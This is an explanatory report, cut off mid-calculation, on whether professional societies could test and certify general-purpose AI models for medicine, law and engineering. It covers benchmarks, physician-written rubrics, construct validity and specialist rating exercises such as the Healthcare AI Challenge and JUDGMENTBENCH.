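# Can Professional Societies Evaluate General-Purpose AI Models for Their Fields?

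## Professional societies, general-purpose models and what certification means

A radiologist asks a chatbot how soon to rescan a patient with a small lung nodule. A solicitor asks the same chatbot for case law on a late claim for unfair dismissal, and a structural engineer asks it to check the sizing of a steel beam. All three get a fluent answer in seconds. Nobody in their professions has tested the chatbot, so they have to decide how far to trust the answer without their profession's help.

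Professional societies are the obvious candidates for that job. These are the membership or standard-setting bodies of a single profession or specialty, such as medical colleges, bar associations and engineering institutes. They already define good work in their field and examine people on it. It is less obvious whether they could do the same for the chatbot, which runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model that performs many kinds of task and was not built for any one profession. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on general-purpose models. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models.

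### How many professionals use the models

Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,004 UK general practitioners in January 2026 for *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*. They found that 52% reported using generative AI in clinical practice. Earlier surveys had found 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. ChatGPT was the most common tool, used by 351 respondents (about 35% of the full sample). Letters were the most common task, but 28% of generative AI users also used it for differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) and 27% for treatment options. The respondents chose to accept an invitation from a website for doctors in return for a £7.50 voucher, so the figures are only a rough guide to the whole profession.

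The pattern is similar among lawyers. The State Bar of Texas reported in *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% use ChatGPT, or about two in five of all attorneys surveyed, and 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular tool made specifically for lawyers.

There is less data on engineers. The National Council of Structural Engineers Associations, a US body, found in *A Transformative Era* (undated) that almost 30% of respondents used AI tools weekly or daily, but that figure covers every kind of AI.

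In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 88% of physicians rated it important that "a trusted entity" validate an AI tool's safety and efficacy and monitor the tool over time. The survey had no question about who that entity should be.

### What professional societies do

The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), based in London, is a fairly typical society. Its *Annual review 2025* describes a charity under a Royal Charter, with a board of trustees, an elected council, and members who pass a "rigorous technical assessment". IStructE publishes technical guidance, which now covers AI, and disciplines its members. A November 2026 news item on its website reports that its Disciplinary Board suspended one member for two years and severely reprimanded another.

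Many societies also accredit organisations, which means formally recognising that they are competent to do a certain kind of work. A radiology college may accredit imaging departments, and engineering institutions accredit degree courses. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, uses "accreditation" more narrowly, to mean recognition that a certification body is competent to certify.

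Professional societies are easily confused with several other kinds of organization. A licensing board decides who may legally practise. A regulator makes and enforces rules for people, firms or products. A trade association represents companies, possibly including those selling the AI. A patient group represents the people affected by the care.

In England and Wales, for example, separate bodies represent and discipline solicitors. The Law Society, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech*, calls itself "the independent professional body for solicitors" and aims to promote, protect and support them. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) handles discipline. In August 2026 the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, after reports of invented case citations in court documents and of confidential client information typed into public chatbots. Under the notice, solicitors remain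 accountable for their work however they prepared it, and those who ignore the notice risk disciplinary action. The SRA does not approve or ban particular tools, and it refers readers to the Law Society, among others, for practical advice.

Elsewhere one body does both jobs. Every practising lawyer in Texas must belong to the State Bar, which also helps discipline them. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) regulates its own members. Its professional standard on responsible AI use took effect in March 2026, according to its *AI in Commercial Property and Construction Report 2026*.

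These powers apply only to people and firms in the profession. A society can suspend an engineer, but it cannot take a chatbot off the market or make a technology company hand over documents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such powers, but only over products that the law counts as medical devices.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to certify

A program that flags possible bleeding on head CT scans is easier to evaluate than a general-purpose model because it accepts one kind of input and gives one of two outputs. An evaluator runs it on scans for which experts have settled the right answer. The program's sensitivity is the share of bleeds it flags, and its specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it does not flag. If both meet an agreed threshold, the result remains meaningful as long as the maker does not change the program and the scans in practice resemble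 those in the test.

Nearly every part of that procedure fails for a general-purpose model, beginning with the intended use. Device regulation starts from what a product is for, and the international vocabulary of testing, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), likewise defines validation in terms of "a specific intended use or application". A chatbot has no fixed use. Its developer can say that it is not for diagnosis while people routinely ask it for diagnoses. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tried to get two popular models to give the sort of clinical decision support that would normally come from a regulated device. The models readily did so across a range of scenarios, although the FDA had authorised neither for the purpose.

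The implications of this are disputed. Martin and Peile (2026), student commentators at Harvard Law School, argue that diagnosis from symptoms falls within the intended use of ChatGPT Health, so the FDA should treat it as a device. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, the agency's position is that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

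A language model can get through device review if its function is limited first. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance in June 2026 for what it describes as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models. Innolitics describes the cleared function as narrow and supervised by clinicians, with a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. A chatbot that will discuss anything has no such limits, so a society that wanted to test one would have to set the scope itself, whether that was "radiology", "follow-up advice on lung nodules", or something in between.

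The models' answers are also hard to evaluate. They are free text, so there is often no single right answer to compare them with, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. If a model gives a dangerous reply one time in twenty, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and asking ten times only lowers that chance to 60%. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the quality of the reply, as Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

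Their larger worry is that a good average score is weak evidence of how a model will perform on tasks outside the test, and users can always invent new ones. The average can also hide the most serious errors. They cite work in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, passed Japan's medical licensing examinations, but language models taking the examinations sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose.

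A test result applies only to the version tested, and the developer may replace that version without asking or even telling the profession. An executive summary that the FDA prepared for a November 2024 meeting already described products that rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often".

Finally, many professionals never use the model directly, because vendors build it into note-taking tools, legal research services and design software. RICS observes that programs surveyors already use every day now include AI features. A vendor adds its own instructions, documents and filters, any of which can make the answers better or worse. The vendor may also know little about the underlying model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the outside developers of these models vary in how much they disclose about training data and evaluation.

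The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is explicitly neither guidance nor policy. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the paper discusses proposals to assess such products roughly as medicine assesses doctors, with licensing examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. These proposals bear directly on professional societies, which have long experience of examining people but rather little of approving devices.

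### What certification is, and what a society could certify

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets a stated standard. Someone must write that standard before anyone can certify a product, and "gives good legal advice" is too vague to serve as one.

A professional society may not count as an independent assessor of AI models that its members use. The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies assessments by who carries them out. A developer that tests its own model makes a first-party assessment. An assessor with "a user interest" in the product, such as a buyer or a group representing buyers, makes a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no user interest, and ISO, on its web page about conformity assessment, treats certification as another name for third-party assessment. Because the members of a bar association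 use chatbots at work, the association's verdict on a chatbot may, on a strict reading, be a second-party assessment, closer to a consumer organisation's product test than to a certificate. That would not discredit the verdict, since the vocabulary puts consumer-protection regulators in the same class. But a society that wanted to certify in the full sense would still have to address its members' user interest.

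It would also have to choose what to assess. There are four possibilities.

- The model itself. An evaluator can send it questions automatically through an API, a programming interface, without any vendor's product in between. Testing how well and how safely a model does the work of one profession is domain evaluation. It differs from horizontal evaluation, which looks for abilities and risks that matter in every field, such as deception, cyberattack or help with weapons, and which specialist safety evaluators mostly handle.
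- The product built on the model, such as a tool that drafts clinic notes. This is closest to what the professional actually uses, and the FDA paper takes the same view: its target is the finished device, "and not the foundation model standing alone".
- The organisation that uses it. A hospital or law firm can show that it checks tools before buying them, trains its staff and records errors. Accreditation fits here.
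- The professional, who can take a course or an examination in using AI. A pass shows that the person knows how to check an answer. It carries no information about the model.

A result for one of these does not carry over to the others. Even if a model passes a hard test of legal research, a law firm's software may run an older version of it, the firm may have no rule about checking citations, and a solicitor may paste the output into a court document unread. The best-known English example, *Ayinde v Haringey*, involved that last kind of failure. According to the SRA, the court referred the solicitor and the barrister to their regulators over false citations and said that lawyers must verify everything they submit, whatever tools they used, so a certificate for the model would not have helped them.

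### A scale of involvement

Professional societies can be involved with AI to very different degrees, and publishing advice on AI is not the same as evaluating it. The following scale runs from least to most involvement.

| Step | What the society does | What a member learns about one particular model |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance to members | Explains how to use AI responsibly | Nothing |
| Checklist | Supplies questions to ask about a tool | Whatever the member manages to find out |
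| Published benchmark | Publishes test cases, a scoring rule and usually results | How it scored on those cases, on that date |
| Badge | Awards a mark to products that meet listed conditions | That it met the conditions, which may be light |
| Certification | States formally, as an independent body, that a product meets a standard | That the tested version met the standard for a named use |
| Continuous monitoring | Keeps checking performance while members use the tool | Whether it still works as well as it did |

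The Institution of Structural Engineers is on the first two steps. In *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, it suggests that a senior engineer review any design an AI produces, which is guidance. It also lists questions for the start of a project, including whether AI tools are "regularly evaluated for relevance and compliance with current standards". The firm has to do that evaluation itself.

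Testing starts at the third step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For free-text answers, the rule is usually a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. An answer might gain points for recommending the right scan and lose points for missing a warning sign. Specialists can apply the rubric by hand, or a model grader (an AI model that scores another model's answers) can do it faster. Publishing the cases lets anyone repeat the test, but the cases can then leak into the training data for the next model, which can score well because it has seen the answers. To prevent this, evaluators use a held-out test set, a collection of cases they keep secret from developers.

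Some professional bodies already award badges to AI products. A badge can look identical to a certificate on a vendor's website, but some badges rest on little more than a vendor's answers to a questionnaire. Certification needs a written standard and an independent assessor. A certificate for a changing model is of little use unless it also names the version and has an expiry date.

Monitoring deals with drift, a change in a tool's performance over time because the tool, or the cases it meets, have changed. One way to detect drift is a registry, a database that collects results from many sites so that each can compare itself with the others. Monitoring may prove to be more than an addition to certification. According to Innolitics, the FDA paper raises the question of whether the agency should accept greater uncertainty before a product reaches the market in return for closer monitoring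 afterwards. A society also doesn't have to take the steps in order, and could run a registry for hospitals without having certified a model.

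## Turning professional competence into a test

A society that wants to go beyond advice and publish a benchmark already has most of the material it needs. Its guidelines set out what the profession considers good practice. Its examination bank holds questions that experts have written, tried out on candidates and revised. Many societies also publish journals with worked cases that include the findings, the reasoning about what they mean and the final diagnosis. Members generally accept their society's rulings on good practice, so it can settle on an answer when two competent specialists disagree.

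Others have been turning this material into tests for years. MedQA, probably the best-known medical benchmark, consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong et al., 2025) lists another benchmark that uses 308 cases from *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that audits and runs medical benchmarks, has its own private test of diagnosis based on 312 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which belongs to the Massachusetts Medical Society.

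### Why a licensing examination is a weak test of a model

Giving a model the examination that people take is no longer very informative, though it is the obvious test. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported in September that a model called Darwin had answered every MedQA question correctly. The InclusionMed researchers ran eight models, large and small, on eight shortlisted benchmarks and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the three best models each scored at least 85 out of 100. When the leading models all get nearly everything right, the small remaining differences may come from flawed questions rather than from ability.

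A perfect score doesn't mean the same for a model as for a person, because licensing questions are especially likely to have leaked into the model's training data. Past exam papers and revision sites are all over the internet. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that such leaks inflate scores, though it doesn't measure by how much, and outsiders can rarely check.

The examination also does not test abilities that examiners can assume a human candidate has. A medical student taking it can already ask a patient what is wrong, notice that an important fact is missing and make sense of untidy notes. An examination question requires none of this, because it puts the relevant facts in one paragraph and offers a short list of answers. Gong and colleagues cite research in which models' diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in conversations with a patient. Newer models show the same weakness.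 In the InclusionMed results from November 2026, seven of the ten top-ranked models did worst on rubric criteria about gathering information and asking for clarification.

The medical profession doesn't rely on multiple choice alone to test people either. The second part of the UK's Medical Licensing Assessment tests clinical and professional skills by having candidates respond to scenarios from practice.

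### How wide is the gap between knowledge and practice?

Researchers have mostly tested models with written exams. In a 2025 systematic review in *JAMA*, Bedi and colleagues sorted 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare by data, task, what they measured and medical specialty. Inside Precision Medicine reports that only 5% of the evaluations used real patient data. About 95% measured accuracy, 16% looked at fairness, bias or toxicity, and 1.2% examined calibration and uncertainty, which includes whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies. The reviewers compared this kind of testing, as others had before them, to certifying a car as roadworthy with a multiple-choice questionnaire. Their search ended in February 2024, so the review describes an early stage of the field.

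Gong and colleagues searched four databases up to the end of August 2025, screened 3,917 records and found 39 medical benchmarks. Of these, 21 tested knowledge, 15 tested practice and 3 tested both. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing examination, but 45% to 69% on the practice benchmarks and only 40% to 50% on safety assessments. They conclude that examination scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

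That may well be true, but these numbers don't prove it, because the percentages come from tests with different scales. On one test the figure may be the share of diagnoses a model got right, while the 60% for HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a share of the points on a rubric. Doctors find some of the practice tests hard too. Physicians working without AI averaged 13% on HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page, which documents an open-source version of the test. A model that scores 60% therefore does far better than the doctors, even though its score is far below its own examination mark. To show that examinations mislead, someone would have to give the same models both kinds of test and find that examination scores don't predict scores on the practice tests.

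### Rubrics written by physicians

Many later tests of professional practice have followed HealthBench's model. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, or roughly ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. AI models generated some of the conversations, and people trying to make models fail wrote others.

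1. The model receives a conversation that ends with a message from a patient or a clinician, and it writes the next reply.
2. Physicians have already written a rubric for that particular conversation, with positive points for some criteria and negative points for others.
3. A model grader decides, one criterion at a time, whether the reply meets it.
4. A formula turns those decisions into a score for the reply:

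> score = sum of the points for every criterion the reply meets (penalties included) ÷ sum of all the positive points

A reply can score below zero if the penalties outweigh the credit. The final score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

The choice of criteria determines what the test measures. In HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) objects that such rubrics reward "exhaustive, risk-averse responses". This probably explains part of the physicians' 13%, since busy doctors tend to write short replies, which earn few completeness points. The paper also points out that the model never gets to ask a follow-up question. Many of the conversations have several turns,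 but the model writes only the last reply.

Later test-writers have changed the scoring. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese counterpart with 2,500 cases, has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten, so a model can't build up a respectable average from a few easy points per case.

### Catalogues of tasks

A rubric is a way to mark replies, but someone still has to choose which situations to test. The MedHELM researchers began by drafting a list of 98 healthcare tasks and asking 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to criticise it. The clinicians made 107 comments, and the list grew to 121 tasks in 22 groups, from planning treatments to scheduling staff. Examination boards start from a similar list, which they call a blueprint.

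The researchers then looked for at least one benchmark for every group. They reused 19 existing benchmarks, adapted 5 datasets and wrote 13 new benchmarks, 12 of them from health records. They keep 14 of the datasets private, partly so that nobody can train a model on them. Still, 15 of the 22 groups have only one benchmark each, which is weak support for any claim about a task such as writing discharge instructions.

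The list exposed a weakness in administration that no examination would have shown. All nine models, which date from early 2025 or before, did worst at administration (0.53 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1) and well at writing clinical notes (0.74 to 0.85).

### The tests of 2026

HealthBench is becoming less useful for comparing models. InclusionMed left it out of its index because it barely distinguished eight very different models, whose scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points. In OpenAI's successor, *HealthBench Professional*, physicians hold the kinds of conversations that clinicians have with ChatGPT at work. Three or more physicians write and settle each rubric, and the scoring adjusts for the length of the reply.

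When OpenAI released the test in April 2026, its GPT-5.4 model scored 48.1, and the same model inside a product for clinicians scored 59.0. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 63.4 without a specialized product, according to the software company Vellum.

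Other new tests require the model to act. In PhysicianBench, it must find information, place orders and document what it did in a simulated health record. CHI-Bench covers US healthcare administration, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The PhysicianBench figure below is the best result among the ten top-ranked models in InclusionMed's index.

| Test | Size | What counts | Best score out of 100 |
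|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 525 conversations | Share of rubric points, adjusted for length | 63.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| PhysicianBench | 100 cases | Share of cases in which the model passes every checkpoint | 62.0 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| CHI-Bench | 75 cases | Share of attempts that pass both the workflow checks and a rubric | 25.3 (Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1) |

The scores aren't comparable across rows, because a single missed checkpoint fails a whole PhysicianBench case, while HealthBench Professional gives partial credit. Still, the best models complete only about a quarter of the administrative work correctly, in the same year that another model got full marks in the medical examination.

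### Does the score measure what its name suggests?

Psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and traits, has been dealing with this problem for about a century. A test has construct validity if its score reflects the ability (the "construct") it is supposed to measure. A test of clinical reasoning can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of clinical reasoning, such as deciding what to ask next, or because the score depends on something else, such as how long the replies are.

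*Beyond Benchmarks* proposes that evaluators borrow the psychometricians' procedure, which begins by defining the ability to be tested. Experts can do this from accounts of good practice, as Google did when it drew on criteria from the UK clinical skills assessment to rate a medical chatbot. Statistics can also help. In one analysis cited in the paper, three underlying abilities (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation in models' scores on 27 tasks.

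Next, the evaluators choose tasks that require the ability, in whatever format suits it. A written exam can't test empathy very well, but a conversation with an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news might. Finally, they check that the scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. If they do, the evaluators have some basis for predicting how a model will handle requests that the test didn't include. A hospital could then have staff focus their checks on cases where the model is likely to perform poorly.

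Few test-writers run that check, and the results so far are discouraging. The MedHELM researchers compared their ranking with a ranking of general ability and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile to the 44th. Two medical tests can rank the same models just as differently. Among the ten top-ranked models in *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Astra had the best score for clinical decision-making on HealthBench Professional (63.6) and Qwen3.8 Max had the worst (41.9). On PhysicianBench, however, Qwen3.8 Max completed 53 of the 100 cases and GPT-6 Astra completed 46. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two sets of published scores works out to roughly zero.

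That is limited evidence, because ten models is a small sample and the researchers picked them for a high overall score that includes both tests, which by itself tends to hide a correlation. Still, a society that published either result as a measure of "clinical competence" would be claiming more than it knew.

An examiner can infer a lot about a person from one ability because human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. *Beyond Benchmarks* cautions that constructs from human psychology may not carry over to AI, so a society would have to establish which abilities go together in a model. The paper also only proposes the psychometric approach, and doesn't report a medical test that anyone has built this way from start to finish.

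### From a guideline sentence to a score

Suppose a radiology society wants to test follow-up advice on lung nodules using this guideline sentence, which is made up but has much the same form as real ones: "In a patient at high risk of lung cancer, a single solid nodule of 6 to 8 mm calls for a repeat CT at 6 to 12 months and another at 18 to 24 months; this schedule does not apply to patients with a known cancer."

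The society first needs a case. A doctor writes that a 58-year-old heavy smoker has a single solid 7 mm nodule, found by chance, and asks when to rescan. The test-writers then break the sentence into statements that a grader can mark yes or no, and add the mistakes they most want to catch. The model under test replies that, given the smoking history, the patient should have another CT in 6 to 12 months and needs no more scans if the nodule has not grown.

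| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a CT at 6 to 12 months | +8 | Yes | +8 |
| Recommends another CT at 18 to 24 months | +5 | No | 0 |
| Connects the schedule to the smoking history | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| Mentions that a known cancer would change the advice | +3 | No | 0 |
| Advises stopping after one stable scan | −6 | Yes | −6 |
| Advises no follow-up at all | −10 | No | 0 |

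The positive points add up to 20 and the reply earns 8 + 4 − 6 = 6, so it scores 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30. The 6-point penalty for stopping early halves the score, which would otherwise be 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60. The guideline sentence doesn't set the size of that penalty, so somebody has to judge how bad it is to miss a slow-growing cancer compared with forgetting to mention an exception.

Averaging can also hide a serious error. A reply that only advised against any follow-up would score −10 ÷ 20 = −0.50. A model that gave one such reply and nine perfect ones would average 0.85, which looks like a good result. A society could instead make the error an automatic fail, but that is a decision about pass marks.

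AI can draft some of the criteria. *ClinAlign* (2026) prompted a model to turn general principles into 7 to 20 concrete, checkable items for a given question. The harder problem is that guidelines cover standard situations. A rubric that follows a guideline closely measures adherence to it, so a reply will lose points for departing from it even with good reason, such as when a patient is too frail for surgery regardless of what the scan shows. Rubric writers have to foresee such cases or leave them out of the test.

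### What a society adds

AI laboratories already hire doctors to do this work on a scale that no society is likely to match. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 26 specialties who have reviewed over 700,000 example replies. Their feedback becomes rubrics. A society would therefore add little if it contributed only medical expertise.

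The laboratory's doctors can give only their own opinions, however good, while a guideline committee can speak for the profession and has to answer to members who think it got something wrong. This difference matters most for the weights, such as the 6 points above, because the evidence doesn't settle them and someone has to choose.

The laboratory also has a stake in the result. OpenAI uses its physicians' feedback both to improve ChatGPT and to measure the improvement. In June 2026 it reported that, across 3,500 reviewed responses, a panel of physicians had rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those written by other physicians. The finding may be sound, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself. For HealthBench Professional, however, OpenAI selected cases partly because they were difficult for its own frontier models, which if anything puts those models at a disadvantage to their rivals. A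 society would still have good reason to pick its own cases.

A society may also have unpublished exam questions that no model has seen. These could serve as a held-out test set if the society can put them to a model without leaking them. The society has to revise its guidelines anyway, so it knows when a test answer has gone out of date.

Professional societies' most practical contribution might be to write test cases for the specialties, skills and countries that existing benchmarks barely cover. In the review by Bedi and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the studies concerned nuclear medicine. InclusionMed's five benchmarks contain 1,034 tasks, but psychiatry, paediatrics, general practice, and obstetrics and gynaecology have 43 to 64 each, and 34 tasks overall mainly test medical calculation. The researchers could identify a country for 338 of the tasks, and it was the United States for 318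 of them. A college of psychiatrists in Kenya or Norway would find almost nothing there about its own patients, medicines or referral rules, and it is better placed than a laboratory in San Francisco to write those cases.

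## Having specialists judge what the models produce

A rubric for lung nodule advice works because the test-writers can list in advance what a good answer contains. That is harder for a full radiology report, where the writer decides which findings to mention and how confidently to describe them. Two good reports on the same X-ray may have few sentences in common, while "there is a nodule" and "there is no nodule" differ by one word. Software can measure how closely a model's report resembles a radiologist's, but *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks*, published in April 2026, points out that these measures capture wording and not clinical validity.

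Later evidence sometimes shows whether a model's answer was right. The Radiological Society of North America held a contest for software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, and researchers tested 1,537 of the algorithms on 10,830 exams. DOTmed reports that pathology results had confirmed whether there was cancer in each case. With those results, no one had to vote on the right answers. Most free-text answers can't be checked this way, so someone who knows the field has to read them.

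### How the Healthcare AI Challenge works

The American College of Radiology (ACR), which has more than 40,000 members, has tried to organise this reading on a large scale. It is a founding member of the Healthcare AI Challenge, which the Boston-area hospital group Mass General Brigham launched in late 2024 with Emory Healthcare and the radiology departments of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Washington.

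The organisers run several models on the same images. A participant logs on, picks a task, such as drafting a report or listing possible diagnoses, and sees the responses. Christoph Wald, who chaired the College's informatics commission, told Fornell in *ACR partners to create AI foundational model assessment website* that the site hides whether a response came from a model or a radiologist. The participant then grades the response on a scale from medical student to attending physician (a fully qualified specialist), according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham pits AI models against each other in arena-style challenge*.

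Health professionals at the member institutions can register, and the College joined so that its members could take part. Mass General Brigham's *Collaborative of Prominent Academic Institutions Launches Groundbreaking Healthcare AI Challenge* explains that only verified professionals can enter the challenges that count towards the rankings. The public can follow the results online. The best models on the leaderboard then compete against human clinicians.

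Radiologists supervise trainees every day, so they need little instruction to recognise "first-year resident" work. But a single grade combines accuracy, thoroughness and style, so a well-written report that misses a fracture might get the same middling grade as a clumsy report that finds it.

Wald argues for the approach on the grounds that nobody can explain how these models work, but "at the very least we can say they do work". Ratings support the slightly weaker claim that specialists find the output acceptable when they see it.

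### The test at the College's 2025 meeting

ACR took the idea to its 2025 annual meeting in Washington, where it invited attendees to rate chest X-ray reports on their phones or at a booth and offered a trophy to the state chapter with the highest participation. Raters saw an X-ray and a report, judged the report's clinical accuracy, and only then learned whether AI or a radiologist had written it.

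113 radiologists made 2,840 blinded ratings of 117 reports. They found 65.4% of the AI reports acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists' reports. Harrison.ai, whose model wrote the AI reports, published both percentages in *Harrison.ai's Foundation Model Achieves Breakthrough Results in Independent US Healthcare AI Challenge*. The College's account of the event covers who took part and who won. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* also describes the results as preliminary.

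Harrison.ai built the model, Harrison.rad.1, specifically for radiology and trained it on millions of scans and reports. It is not a general-purpose model, so the result is very weak evidence of what happens when a radiologist uploads an X-ray to ChatGPT.

The human reports are the most useful part of the design. Without them, a 65.4% acceptance rate would look alarming, but the radiologists also rejected about a fifth of their colleagues' work. What that fifth means is unclear. Perhaps a fifth of the human reports were poor and nearly everyone rejected them, or perhaps nearly every report displeased a fifth of its readers. Each report received about 24 ratings on average, so the organisers could find out by publishing the votes for each one. (The ratings also cluster on just 117 reports, which makes them less informative than 2,840 ratings of different reports.)

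Harrison.ai goes further in its release, saying that participants could not reliably tell AI reports from human ones. The release gives no figure for how often they guessed correctly, and they accepted the AI reports less often than the human ones.

### What has happened with general-purpose models?

The Challenge was supposed to cover these as well. CIO Dive reported at the launch that the Challenge would begin with nine models, including products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and would publish rankings by the end of the year. ACR still listed it among its initiatives in a February 2026 letter to the US health department. ACR also reported that Wald presented it at a European radiology congress that year as a way to assess generative AI. Neither the letter nor the report on the congress gives a score for a general-purpose model. When members at the College's own 2026 meeting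 asked about evaluating AI, the panel directed them to the College's product directory and monitoring registry, according to ACR. *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), in Imaging Technology News, describes the College's newest programme, which accredits facilities that use AI.

A smaller study, *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), does include a general-purpose model. Ten clinicians rated the concluding summaries of 200 cancer CT reports without knowing who or what had written them. Each summary had three versions, written by a radiologist, a model customised for the hospital, and a general-purpose model. The radiologists who rated them clearly liked the general-purpose version least. Those who hadn't written the originals had no preference between the human summaries and the custom model's.

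The three oncologists in the study, however, showed no significant preference. Three people are too few to show much, and several of the researchers work for Rad AI, a company in this business. But the oncologists' opinion matters because oncologists read these summaries and act on them. A vote among a radiology college's members measures what radiologists want from a report, which may not be what the referring doctor needs.

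### Radiology's Last Exam

Specialists can also take the test themselves. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 difficult images to four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five frontier models, and asked for a single diagnosis per image. Blinded experts gave 1 point for an exact match, 0.5 for a partly correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers ran each model three times.

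The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. These results are from August 2025 and are weak evidence of how current models would perform. AIgazine reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% in a later run. Google has since replaced that model too.

Gemini 3.0 Pro may not have overtaken the trainees, despite those figures. Datta and colleagues also report the trainees' scores by type of scan: 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these average about 56%, which is inconsistent with an overall score of 45%. If the breakdown is right, the model was still behind the trainees.

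The researchers accepted only cases with one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could make from the image. This makes the answers easy to grade, but it excludes cases in which a good radiologist would list several possibilities and recommend another scan. The prompt also told the models not to express uncertainty.

Graders don't have to be specialists if they have an answer key. In a Mass General Brigham study of 21 general-purpose models, medical students scored the answers to 29 cases against a reference manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did badly at listing other possible diagnoses. Mass General Brigham reports that overall scores ranged from 64% to 78%, with GPT-5 and Grok 4 at the top.

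No professional society ran either of these tests or DALPHIN, a pathology benchmark that involved 31 pathologists. Radiology's Last Exam needed only eight human readers, while the College got 113 radiologists to take part at a single meeting.

### Rubrics or the better of two answers?

Without an answer key, an assessor can score each answer against a rubric or pick the better of two answers. It is hard to tell which method works better, because rubrics and expert preferences are themselves the usual ways to define a good answer.

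In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got around this by creating the differences in quality themselves. For 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness and three other respects. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared the same three in pairs. The researchers then checked which method ranked the answers in the intended order.

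When lawyers compared two answers, they picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. With the rubrics, that answer got the higher score only 54.2% of the time (counting a tie as half), hardly better than chance. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

The gap widened when the researchers pooled everyone's judgments on each task. They measured the result with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

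Pooling judgments helps because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Each task had about 17 judgments on each pair of quality levels. If every judgment is independent and has a two-thirds chance of being right, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But pooling can't fix a rubric that misses the relevant differences. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, the better and worse answers received the same number of points.

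Pooling doesn't remove a bias that most judges share either, and here there was an obvious candidate. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The researchers therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones and asked some of the lawyers to judge again. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the longer answer as much as it hurts the shorter one, and nothing else changed, the two effects work out as follows:

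> effect of length = (70.3 − 43.7) ÷ 2 = 13.3 percentage points
>
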